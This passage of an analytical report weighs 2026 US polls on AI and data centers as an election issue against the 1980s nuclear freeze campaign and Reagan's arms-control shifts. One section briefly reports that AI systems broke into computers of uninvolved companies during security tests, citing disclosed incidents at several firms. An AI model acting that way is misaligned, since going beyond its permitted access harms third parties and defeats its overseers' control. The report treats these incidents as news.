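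AI also ranked low when pollsters named it. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, placed AI 30th of 40 issues. The survey used maxdiff, a method in which people typically see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important of each set, so nobody has to rank all 40 at once.

AI was also gaining importance faster than any other issue that Blue Rose tracked. An issue near the bottom has more room to rise, and the coalition had an interest in showing that voters cared about data centers. The trend is still plausible, because data centers barely figured in national politics before 2026.

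Many polls could not have detected such a rise, because their lists of issues did not include AI. In February, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked voters in contested districts which issue Congress should make a top priority. The options included taxes, abortion and foreign affairs, but not AI. In April, Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate 13 national problems, and AI was not one of them.

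The issue that voters most often rank first can change within a month. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of likely voters, 28 percent chose threats to democracy as the top issue, up from 18 percent in June, while the economy fell from 38 percent to 27 percent. In July, 84 percent of respondents chose one of these two issues, immigration or health care, leaving 16 percent for everything else.

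### The midterm polls side by side

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) is the most useful collection of election polls on the subject. It compares three Election Day surveys and a poll by the firm TrueDot. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported a figure from NBC's last poll before the election. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives the ranking of top issues from the Associated Press's own survey of voters. The CBS result comes from *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). The oldest poll in the table is from May, when Napolitan News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters.

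| Poll | What people had to decide | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | what drove their vote | AI: 1%, last on the list | Mills |
| NBC News, October | the most important issue facing the country | AI data centers: 3% | Reason |
| TrueDot, October | the most important issue in their vote | data centers: 3%, 14th of 15 | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll, election | the most important issue facing the country | the economy: about 40%; the state of democracy: about 30% | PBS News |
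| AP Voter Poll, election | whether AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% | Lundry |
| NBC News exit poll | how big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | crucial: 23%; major: 33% | Lundry |
| CBS News exit poll | whether data centers were a major factor | over half | CBS News |
| Napolitan News, May | how important candidates' views on data centers would be to their vote | very: 26%; somewhat: 45% | Napolitan News |

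The sources disagree partly because they address different subjects. Buchanan was talking about AI, whereas TrueDot asked about data centers. Accounts of the NBC exit poll differ on whether voters were judging "AI and data centers" or "AI data centers". The first wording would cover voters who fear AI but have no opinion about data centers.

The number of issues people could choose matters more. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. AI and data centers were well behind at 56 percent. These figures total 382 percent, which means the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues that highly, so the ratings can't show which issue decided a person's vote.

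The CBS figure adds little to NBC's. The two networks have shared exit poll interviews in past elections, so both figures may come from the same voters.

TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly dividing its sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent reported an influence. Lundry concludes that many people will credit an issue with some influence if the question assumes that it mattered.

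OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and needs data centers, so it had reason to welcome low numbers. This matters less for the experiment, because OpenAI paid for both halves. NBC also found that 3 percent named data centers as a top issue, the same share as TrueDot, although NBC asked about the country and TrueDot asked about the respondent's own vote.

Reason magazine argues that 3 percent is a sign of importance, because nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024. It also points out that the main complaint about data centers is their effect on electricity prices, and that cost-of-living issues led the same NBC poll. These are reasonable points, and they suggest that opposition to data centers grew and strengthened an older complaint about prices. Neither is evidence of how many people changed their votes.

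### Which figure best predicts lost votes

No question in the table measures whether anyone switched their vote, so the formula for lost margin still requires a guess at the switching rate. Top-issue questions give a better estimate than factor questions of the share of voters whose vote the issue decides, because respondents have to choose it over their other concerns. If AI data centers decided the vote for 3 percent of the electorate and a net 10 percent of those voters switched, the officeholder would lose 0.6 points of margin. With 56 percent and the same switching rate, the loss would be 11.2 points, which would make data centers one of the most powerful issues in modern American politics.

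The 3 percent could still be too low. Someone who ranks data centers third might change their vote over them if the candidates seem equally good on the first two issues. It could also be too high, since some people who rank data centers first would never vote for the other party. TrueDot's 33 percent is a more believable upper limit than 56 percent, but most of those people probably had other reasons to vote as they did.

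The exit polls offer some indirect evidence about switching. According to CBS News, most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. CBS News (2026) reported on election night that opponents of local data centers in Ohio voted for Democrat Sherrod Brown, who defeated Republican senator Jon Husted.

Both results could have occurred even if nobody had switched. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If an electorate had equal numbers of each and everyone voted for their own party, opponents of data centers would vote Democratic by 58 percent to 42 percent, because a larger share of Democrats oppose them.

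Republicans who opposed data centers are a better test, because voting for a Democrat would have been a change for most of them. They were a majority of Republican voters, yet CBS News found that self-identified Republicans predominantly voted for Republican candidates. Most Republicans who opposed data centers therefore did not oppose them strongly enough to vote for a Democrat. Some may have switched, and a few thousand of them could matter in a close race.

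*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, argues that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may nonetheless have contributed to their defeat. Its main evidence is an August survey in which 65 percent of Americans and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. The survey shows that data centers were unpopular with both parties' supporters, but not that Republicans lost votes because of them.

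There are signs that Democrats gained issue ownership. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points in a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. But Climate Power wanted Democrats to campaign on the issue, and voters in a year of large Democratic victories may have preferred the party on many issues without thinking much about each one. The advantage will be stronger evidence of issue ownership if it lasts until a year when Democrats are unpopular.

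### What people mean by AI

Voters' worries about AI include jobs, electricity prices, children's safety, misinformation and catastrophe, and a politician would address these in different ways. None of the polls discussed here includes all five in a single list, so the worries can be ranked only roughly, and there is little evidence on where children's safety and misinformation belong.

Electricity prices have the clearest connection to voting. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid, and 13 percent water use. Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bills. Many households were already struggling to pay their electricity bills. In a Consumer Reports survey, about four in five people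 who had lived in the same home for three years said their bill had gone up.

Environmental worries can appear more common when people answer in their own words. In the University of Massachusetts survey, 28 percent of respondents cited environmental harm when explaining their opposition and 15 percent cited quality of life, including noise, according to Talking Points Memo. That survey presumably included water under environmental harm, while TrueDot counted it separately. The Associated Press found in September that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

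Job losses seem to worry more people than data centers' electricity use does, but they had less effect on how people ranked the issues. In a Cygnal survey of likely voters in early February, 62 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, 9 percent expected the opposite, and 19 percent thought the two would roughly balance. These predictions are about the whole economy, and people who expect others to lose their jobs may feel safe in their own. Only 1 to 3 percent named unemployment in Gallup's surveys from January to September.

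Catastrophe probably comes last as a reason for voting. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent said they were concerned about human survival, but the pollster had just raised the subject. TrueDot's "AI harms" category accounted for only 15 percent of worries about data centers, and it could include people who dislike chatbots or surveillance as well as those who fear a catastrophe. These polls found no evidence that AI catastrophic risk moved a measurable number of votes in 2026.

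Analysts disagree about whether concern over data centers reflected a wider fear of AI. Lundry says the midterms were about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it that voters could see and vote against. In the Newsweek discussion that Mills reported, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers. Buchanan's focus groups partly support Persily's view. Participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance.

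Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same audience that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but weren't angry about any specific thing AI was doing. TrueDot found something similar, with 28 percent saying their vote had been affected by politicians who weren't listening and 23 percent by the facilities themselves. A candidate could respond to that complaint by holding more public hearings, without taking a position on advanced AI.

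The clearest evidence that voters see AI development and local data centers as different issues comes from supporters of President Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), almost 55 percent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations. Only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose one. Presumably, some of them want AI development to continue but don't want the data centers nearby.

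### How strongly people feel

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of a data center in their area in May 2026, and 48 percent were strongly opposed. In CNBC's October poll, 63 percent of voters didn't want one nearby and 13 percent did.

Voters oppose data centers more strongly closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 percent to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. A member of Congress voting on national AI policy therefore faces less public opposition than a town council considering a building permit. On the day of the midterms, opponents of data centers won nearly all the local ballot measures about them.

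When pollsters asked about data centers and offered a top answer such as "very important" or "crucial", about a quarter of people chose it, with 26 percent for Napolitan News, 23 percent for NBC and about 25 percent for the Associated Press. These similar figures suggest that roughly a quarter of voters believe they care a great deal about data centers. But Leeper and Robison's results give little reason to expect all of them to base their vote on the issue, and only about one voter in thirty put data centers first.

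There is less evidence about how strongly people want AI itself regulated. Ipsos and Cygnal asked about government action and a crackdown without mentioning possible drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a lead for China. Only people who disliked regulation in general had a reason to say no.

The CNBC poll came closer to presenting a real choice, because a pause would mean giving up progress in the meantime. Among members of Trump's movement, 27 percent preferred a pause, which Trump has not proposed, and twice as many wanted development to continue. This group is probably friendlier to the administration's AI policy than most voters are, so its answers don't represent the whole electorate. They do suggest that support for rules may not extend to stopping development until the rules are ready.

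### Whether the events of 2026 raised AI's rank

Dramatic news can push an issue up Gallup's list within weeks. In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of companies uninvolved in testing them. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, as described in its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents involving their own models in August and September. If such incidents raise the salience of AI risk, Gallup's August survey was the first that could have shown it.

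The table below combines Gallup's running totals with Gallup (2026), a detailed release on the July survey. It includes two other subjects for comparison.

| 2026 survey | Technology | Unemployment, jobs | Immigration | War in the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | less than 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| February | less than 0.5% | 2% | 20% | less than 0.5% |
| March | less than 0.5% | 3% | 14% | 5% |
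| April | 1% | 2% | 11% | 8% |
| May | less than 0.5% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| June | less than 0.5% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| July | less than 0.5% | 1% | 12% | 3% |
| August | 1% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| September | 1% | 1% | 10% | 7% |

Mentions of technology rose to 1 percent in August, just after the first disclosure of a break-in, and stayed there in September. The timing is consistent with the disclosure raising concern, but the change is tiny. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July, and in a sample of that size "less than 0.5 percent" means fewer than six people, before weighting, so a rise to 1 percent can come from one or two additional answers. The figure had also reached 1 percent before the disclosure, in April and, according to Gallup (2026), in December 2025.

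Gallup's question was sensitive enough to detect a larger effect. Mentions of immigration rose from 10 to 20 percent between January and February, and mentions of war in the Middle East rose from less than half a percent in February to 8 percent in April. Mentions of Cuba rose even faster in 1962. The AI break-ins had not produced a comparable increase in mentions of AI by September.

One likely reason is that the break-ins had few visible victims. The models got into company systems during security tests, and most people would have noticed no difference. A war brings casualties and higher fuel prices, and nightly news coverage keeps it in people's minds. People also needed some technical explanation to see why the incidents were alarming. These explanations are guesses, but they fit the history of nuclear war, which ranked highest as a public concern when leaders, missiles and summits were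 constantly in the news.

Fears about white-collar jobs grew more gradually. In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause, according to Axios. Most of the gap came from companies not hiring rather than layoffs. Jobs that are never advertised are harder for reporters to cover than a factory closure, which happens on a specific date and leaves a crowd of angry workers. Before the report came out, Gallup's figures for unemployment moved between 1 and 3 percent, with no upward trend.

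Concern was higher on a question that did not force people to choose among problems. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) found that 36 percent of Americans called unemployment a very big problem in April 2026, up from 25 percent in February 2025. Even so, unemployment tied for last among the 13 problems listed. The role of money in politics ranked first, at 74 percent.

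AI may not be the cause of that increase. Between the two surveys, the share calling unemployment a very big problem rose by 18 points among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, but by only 4 points among Republicans and people who lean Republican. Fear of AI taking jobs would have to differ greatly between the parties to produce that gap. A simpler explanation is that people judge the economy more harshly when the other party holds the White House. In May 2024, when a Democrat was president, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call unemployment a very big problem.

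## What candidates did about the fear of nuclear war

Politicians changed what they said about nuclear war before it rose in Gallup's rankings. In October 1982, only 3 percent of Americans named war or international tensions as the top problem. By then, the nuclear freeze had come within two votes of winning in the House of Representatives, candidates were advertising their support for it, and President Reagan had publicly sided with antinuclear protesters while opposing their main demand. The freeze movement was growing quickly, and politicians were thinking about the votes they might lose over it later.

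### Reagan's first concessions

Reagan's administration took office in January 1981 with little interest in arms control, and its first major arms control proposal was a response to protests in Europe. Large crowds were demonstrating against a U.S. plan to station cruise and Pershing missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 to counter Soviet missiles. On November 18, 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union gave up its own intermediate-range missiles.

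Reagan later traced this "zero option" to European politics and the protests there, in a passage the historian Wittner quotes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Several officials have said they expected Moscow to refuse. Thomas Graham, who worked on arms control, called the offer a "formula for stalemate" that would let the deployment go ahead. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was wary of it at first because he feared the Soviets would accept, according to his aide Richard Perle.

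White House staff were watching the American movement closely by the spring of 1982. In a memo of April 16, quoted by the historian Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, an aide named Red Cavaney warned that the freeze would probably take over public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". He advised against mocking people who believed in it. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not co-opt any significant part of the movement without adopting its language.

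On April 17, Reagan said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* presents this as part of a dramatic change in the administration's rhetoric. Cavaney's memo probably didn't prompt the first remark, since it was only a day old and Reagan had already told reporters on March 31 that a nuclear war would have no winners.

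Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, gave the most direct statement of an electoral motive. He recalled that the White House saw the freeze as "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election in '84". He ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, and told each to make at least four trips around the country within 30 days to argue the administration's case. The effort lasted about a year. He gave this account long afterward, but the memos from 1982 show the same concern.

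Reagan's staff worried particularly about Catholics, whom he had carried by only 47 percent to 46 in 1980. The American bishops were drafting a letter that condemned the arms race. Maar found an unsigned memo from December 1982 that predicted growing losses among Catholic voters in 1984 unless the president countered the bishops by stressing his opposition to abortion. The memo proposed no change in nuclear policy.

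Some conservatives thought Reagan had already conceded too much. Terry Dolan, who chaired a conservative political action committee, complained in July 1982 that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. By then American and Soviet negotiators were discussing long-range weapons in Geneva.

### The freeze in the 1982 campaign

Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had proposed a freeze on deploying long-range weapons in 1979, before the national campaign existed. In March 1982, Hatfield and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected it in June and endorsed Reagan's plan for reductions instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982). But the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze, with seven Republicans voting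 for it, according to the Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*.

The full House voted on August 5. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, proposed replacing the freeze with a text that the administration supported, and won 204 to 202. If one supporter had switched sides, the substitute would have failed on a tie. Reagan (1982) noted in *Diary Entry* that his phone calls to members had worked.

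Broomfield's text also used the word "freeze". It called for an agreement that "freezes strategic nuclear forces at equal and substantially reduced levels", according to the summary in Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982). The original proposal would have frozen both countries' forces at their existing levels. Under Broomfield's, the two countries would first negotiate reductions, and the United States could keep building weapons in the meantime.

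The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. Only 29 members had missed the earlier vote on Broomfield's substitute, so at least 40 of those who had opposed it went on to vote for the amended resolution. Having lost on the freeze, they could still tell constituents that they had voted for arms control. In a statement, Reagan (1982) welcomed the result as a sign of Americans' determination to seek peace through arms control agreements.

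Candidates addressed nuclear war in their commercials that autumn. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), a public television broadcast, showed several of these commercials. Gerry Sikorski, a Democrat running for the House in Minnesota, said he wanted his daughter to grow up free from the threat of nuclear disaster. In Washington State, the Republican Doug Jewett attacked Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, for opposing the freeze. Jackson's commercial called talk of limited nuclear war "nonsense" and proposed cutting both countries' arsenals, to zero if possible.

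Jerry Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in California, ran a commercial in which celebrities and ordinary people said what they wanted to keep doing, and a child said, "I want to go on living." An announcer then told viewers that Brown's opponent, Pete Wilson, opposed the nuclear freeze. The commercial caused such controversy that Brown's campaign withdrew it after a week.

Opponents of the freeze tried to make the difference between themselves and its supporters look smaller. John Rousselot, a California Republican whom a pro-freeze committee had targeted for defeat, said on the same broadcast that he too favored a freeze, if the two countries reached it in a "positive and constructive way". He cited his vote for Broomfield's substitute as evidence. If voters believed him, the freeze would give them no reason to prefer his opponent.

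Andrew Kohut, then Gallup's president, explained on the broadcast why such a position might appeal to voters. Close to 70 percent of Americans supported a mutual, verifiable freeze, but about 60 percent did not trust the Soviets to comply with one. A politician could agree with both majorities by supporting a freeze in principle and attaching enough conditions to it.

Reagan also attacked the people behind the movement. On October 4, he said that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired it and were "manipulating many honest and sincere people". He thus blamed the organizers without criticizing the larger number of voters who merely liked the idea. In November, he charged that "Soviet agents" had instigated the movement.

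In a TIME poll of registered voters that December, 39 percent agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, although the magazine called the claim totally unsupported. The share who saw the freeze as a genuine grassroots movement had fallen from 38 percent in June to 32 percent. Over two months, the share who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71 to 59 percent. The poll can't show which of Reagan's arguments was responsible, but opinion moved toward his position despite his attacks.

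### Voting for a freeze and for a new missile

The MX missile was the clearest test of how far Congress would go to support a freeze. It was a land-based missile with ten warheads that could each hit a different target, and an immediate freeze on production and deployment would have stopped it. The House endorsed the freeze in May 1983 but voted to fund the MX less than three weeks later.

| Date | Proposal before the House | For | Against |
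|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 1982 | Replace the freeze with Broomfield's text | 204 | 202 |
| December 7, 1982 | Delete funds for the MX | 245 | 176 |
| May 4, 1983 | Call for a mutual freeze | 278 | 149 |
| May 24, 1983 | Approve funds for the MX | 239 | 186 |
| November 1, 1983 | Stop funding the MX | 208 | 217 |

The MX had looked close to defeat after the 1982 elections. The December vote removed $988 million, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 751* (1982). The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* attributed the result partly to the lesson members drew from the elections. Geraldine Ferraro, a New York Democrat whom Walter Mondale later chose as his running mate, had voted for the missile twice but now voted against it. "I'm very much for the nuclear freeze," she said. Members also disliked the administration's "dense pack" plan for basing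 the missiles. In a TIME poll that week, 35 percent of voters wanted the country to produce the MX and 51 percent were opposed.

The House took up the freeze again in early 1983. Two Massachusetts representatives, Democrat Edward Markey and Republican Silvio Conte, sponsored one resolution. Clement Zablocki, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the one that reached the floor. Lobbying papers in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (1 of 16)* show that the movement's allies still listed Ferraro among the swing members they needed to visit.

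In March, the House rejected attempts to exempt Reagan's nuclear buildup from the proposed freeze and to make the freeze only an option, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. The full debate took 42 hours over six days. In *The nuclear freeze resolution*, the journalist Mackay judged the result "more political than substantive".

Before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a provision that would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The resolution was nonbinding. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) shows how much room it left for new weapons:

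- American and Soviet negotiators would "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze.
- Until both countries ratified an agreement, the United States could go on modernizing and deploying its weapons.
- Even under a freeze, either country could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type.

A member could therefore vote for the freeze on May 4 and for the MX on May 24 without contradicting the text. The two measures received a total of 517 yes votes (for the MX vote, see Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983). The House has 435 members, so at least 82 of them, nearly 30 percent of those who voted for the freeze, must have supported both.

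The administration also gave them an argument for doing so. A presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft had recommended the MX as part of a plan that included arms control. After the Senate also approved the funds, Reagan (1983) said in *Statement on Senate Approval of Funding for the MX Missile* that the votes would carry the country "forward on the road to genuine arms reductions". He had said the House's freeze resolution was "greatly improved" by its amendments, but still refused to support it (Reagan, 1983).

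News clippings in the Reagan Library's *MX Missiles* (1983) report that 18 Republican senators wrote to Reagan on May 26 that their support for flight-testing the MX did not mean they agreed to deploy 100 missiles. In return for their support, they demanded a new American negotiating position, a smaller missile with a single warhead, and a plan to reduce both countries' arsenals gradually.

The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In November, an attempt in the House to stop the MX failed by nine votes, and another failed in May 1984. Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) found that members from the 11 southern states supported the missile more strongly than those from any other region. Maar concludes that many members' commitment to the freeze was rhetorical. The votes support that conclusion, although Congress eventually limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the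 number planned in 1983.

### What the Democrats' pollsters advised

In August 1983, the Democrats' congressional campaign committee had Peter Hart's polling firm interview 1,032 registered voters. A copy of the confidential results reached the files of Morton Blackwell, a White House aide, and is now in the Reagan Library's *Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee*. The interviewers asked which party would do a better job on various issues, and Hart compared the answers with those from November 1981.

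| Issue | Democrats–Republicans, 1981 | Democrats–Republicans, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the nuclear arms race | 35–25 | 50–18 |
| Keeping world peace | 31–22 | 35–23 |
| Reducing unemployment | 45–22 | 53–20 |
| Ensuring a strong national defense | 16–62 | 24–48 |

The Democrats' lead on limiting the arms race had grown from 10 points to 32. By this measure, they clearly owned the issue. They still trailed by 24 points on national defense, but the wording of that question had changed, so its results for the two years are hard to compare.

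But the nuclear issue was less useful to them than a 32-point lead suggests. When Hart's interviewers asked voters to name the nation's most important problems, 33 percent said jobs and 18 percent said war, peace or the arms race. On a list of 11 possible worries, an arms race that led to nuclear war ranked eighth. Voters also rated 13 arguments for a Democratic majority in Congress. Only 22 percent found the argument about controlling the arms race very convincing, compared with 41 percent for the argument that Democrats would protect Medicare. Just one argument, about limiting campaign contributions from political action groups, scored lower than the one about the arms race.

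People concerned about war preferred Democratic candidates for Congress by 52 percent to 22, nearly the same margin as people concerned about jobs (52 to 24). Many people presumably belonged to both groups, so concern about war may have won the party few supporters it would not have had anyway.

The pollsters advised Democrats to criticize Reagan for doing too little to prevent war, but also to "hold the middle on the defense issue", warning that voters did not want peace at any price. They most strongly recommended the themes of fairness, the environment and security for older people. Their interviews ended before the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner on September 1, an attack that made appearing soft on Moscow even riskier.

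Senator Alan Cranston of California built his campaign for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination around the freeze. He did poorly in the first contests and dropped out. Maar says that many freeze activists preferred Jesse Jackson, while the more pragmatic ones supported Mondale. Mondale became the nominee, and Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the party included the freeze in its platform.

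Mondale campaigned much as Hart's pollsters had advised. On October 21, in *The Second Presidential Debate of 1984* (1984), he defended a mutual freeze but said, "I don't trust the Russians," and that he would accept only what the United States could verify. He opposed the MX and the B-1 bomber but listed other weapons he supported, including cruise missiles, the Pershing, Trident submarines, the stealth bomber and a new small missile.

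One of Mondale's commercials showed him on the deck of the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, watching fighters take off. Reagan replied in the debate that Mondale would have had no ship to stand on if he had gotten his way when the Navy was planning it. The commercial addressed the Democrats' weakness on defense but did not remind voters of the party's lead on arms control. Voters who feared nuclear war could still see differences between the candidates on the freeze, the MX and missile defense, but the two sounded much alike on the general aim of verified arms reductions.

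### From missile defense to the January speech

On March 23, 1983, while the House was still debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposal to research a system that could stop incoming missiles. The proposal let him respond to the fear of nuclear war without an agreement with Moscow or a halt to new American weapons.

Some of Reagan's allies saw beforehand that such a program would be politically useful. Maar quotes a July 1982 letter in which the physicist Edward Teller told Reagan that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. The letter shows that Reagan had heard the argument, but not that it persuaded him. The announcement surprised even Secretary of State George Shultz, which fits a personal project of Reagan's better than a planned campaign against the freeze.

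In the 1984 debate, Reagan called missile defense more humane than threatening to kill millions of people and said he would share it with the Soviets. Mondale objected that it would cost about a trillion dollars and leave computers to decide whether to start a war.

On January 16, 1984, ten months after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Reagan gave the most conciliatory speech of his first term. He said the two countries' foremost common interest was to avoid war and reduce arms, and he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". He also imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple meeting by chance and talking about their children.

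In January 1984, the presidential election was less than ten months away. Richard Wirthlin, the Reagan pollster who drafted the re-election plan, later recalled that he and other strategists considered the fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability". In June, July and early August, they thought Mondale was "within striking distance". Reagan won 49 of 50 states (Cooper, 2025, *Roundtable*), but his strategists could not have known in January that he would. Wirthlin's recollection is better evidence of what they feared than of how many votes were at risk.

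The speech also had a diplomatic purpose. Its main writer, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, said he considered what the Soviets could accept when he drafted it. He acknowledged that the American public was focused on arms control.

The evidence of an electoral motive is stronger for Reagan's actions that September. Mondale had been attacking him for never holding a summit with a Soviet leader. Wittner writes that this charge stung Reagan into inviting the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to the White House, where photographers from around the world recorded the visit.

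### Why Reagan changed course

Wittner argues that Reagan and other officials made disarmament a priority because of pressure from the movement and public opinion. Much of that pressure reached them through Congress and nervous European allies. McFarlane said the White House needed political support to get money for weapons, and that this required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Maar, who also thinks the movement was effective, places David Cortright's *Peace Works* (1993) on the same side of the debate.

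In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Knopf (2018) makes the narrower claim that the freeze movement forced the administration to negotiate sooner than it wanted. The administration had wanted to finish modernizing its weapons before starting new talks. Knopf argues that protest had little influence on the details once talks began. He took part in the movement as a student, but his conclusion does not flatter the activists, whose proposal never became policy.

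*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), an earlier statistical study, found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control during the Cold War. Rising international tension can lead to both protests and talks, so the correlation alone would not show that protest led to the talks. The White House memos are further evidence that it did, because in them officials discuss how to respond to the movement itself.

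Beth Fischer's book *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) puts the change later and gives Reagan a more personal role in it. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarizes her argument that the administration completely reversed its Soviet policy in ten weeks. On October 31, 1983, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam described the Soviet Union as the greatest threat to world security, and on January 16, 1984, Reagan stressed common interests. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Fischer believes Reagan had come to fear that confrontation could get out of control and end in nuclear war.

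Several events that autumn could have had this effect. The destruction of the Korean airliner showed how human error might lead to disaster. Reagan saw *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". The film changed few viewers' opinions about policy, but it may have influenced the president more.

In November, the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and alarmed some Soviet leaders, according to the Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation*. McFarlane said in a 2009 interview, quoted by the National Security Archive, that the Soviet reaction was on Reagan's mind during his trip to Asia that November. Two days after returning, Reagan wrote that he and Shultz had discussed a channel for direct contact outside the bureaucracy.

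These events cannot explain the changes of 1982. About 19 months before *The Day After*, Reagan said that a nuclear war could not be won, and the Geneva talks on long-range weapons began more than a year before the airliner was shot down. Shultz had also persuaded him in March 1983 to set aside the zero option for a compromise. Matlock recalled that when he joined the White House staff, some months before the January speech, he was told that Reagan had decided it was time to negotiate. The war scare may have made Reagan more determined, but he was already moving toward negotiation. Fischer's comparison also begins with a speech by Dam, so some of the contrast may come from the difference between two speakers.

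Reagan denied that he had changed. When asked in the 1984 debate about his milder language, he said, "I retract nothing that I have said." He said he had first needed to rebuild American defenses and speak realistically about the Soviets, and that doing so had got their attention. A president running for re-election would be unlikely to say that protesters or fear had changed his mind. But he was later willing to negotiate well beyond what an election required.

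The best evidence for Reagan's sincerity comes from his second term, when he could not run again. He met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, and McFarlane recalled that he was eager to do so. At Reykjavik in 1986, the two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear arsenals, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*. Reagan continued to pursue the 1987 missile treaty even though, as Shultz told him, all the real opposition to it came from Republicans.

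But political pressure had not disappeared. Nuclear war ranked higher in Gallup's surveys after the 1984 election than before it, and Shultz warned Reagan that Congress would not support key weapons without meaningful negotiations. Knopf suggests the two explanations may be connected, since there is some evidence that the freeze movement brought out antinuclear feelings Reagan already had.

A third view is that politicians absorbed the movement by adopting its language while keeping most of the weapons. The political scientist David Meyer is closely associated with this view, and the House votes of May 1983 fit it well. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) also fits it well. It argues that after the backlash of the early 1980s the administration justified its existing policies by redefining "strategic stability", a term for conditions in which neither side gains by striking first. The new American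 missiles began arriving in Europe on schedule in late 1983.

This view explains Reagan's first term better than his second. In 1987, Gorbachev stopped making limits on missile defense a condition for removing intermediate-range missiles, and he was willing to accept the zero option that Reagan's government had proposed. Shultz thought that backing out after defending the offer for so long would be "political dynamite". That December, the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of this type, including the American ones that some of the offer's designers had meant to protect by proposing it.

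## Whether fear of nuclear war moved votes

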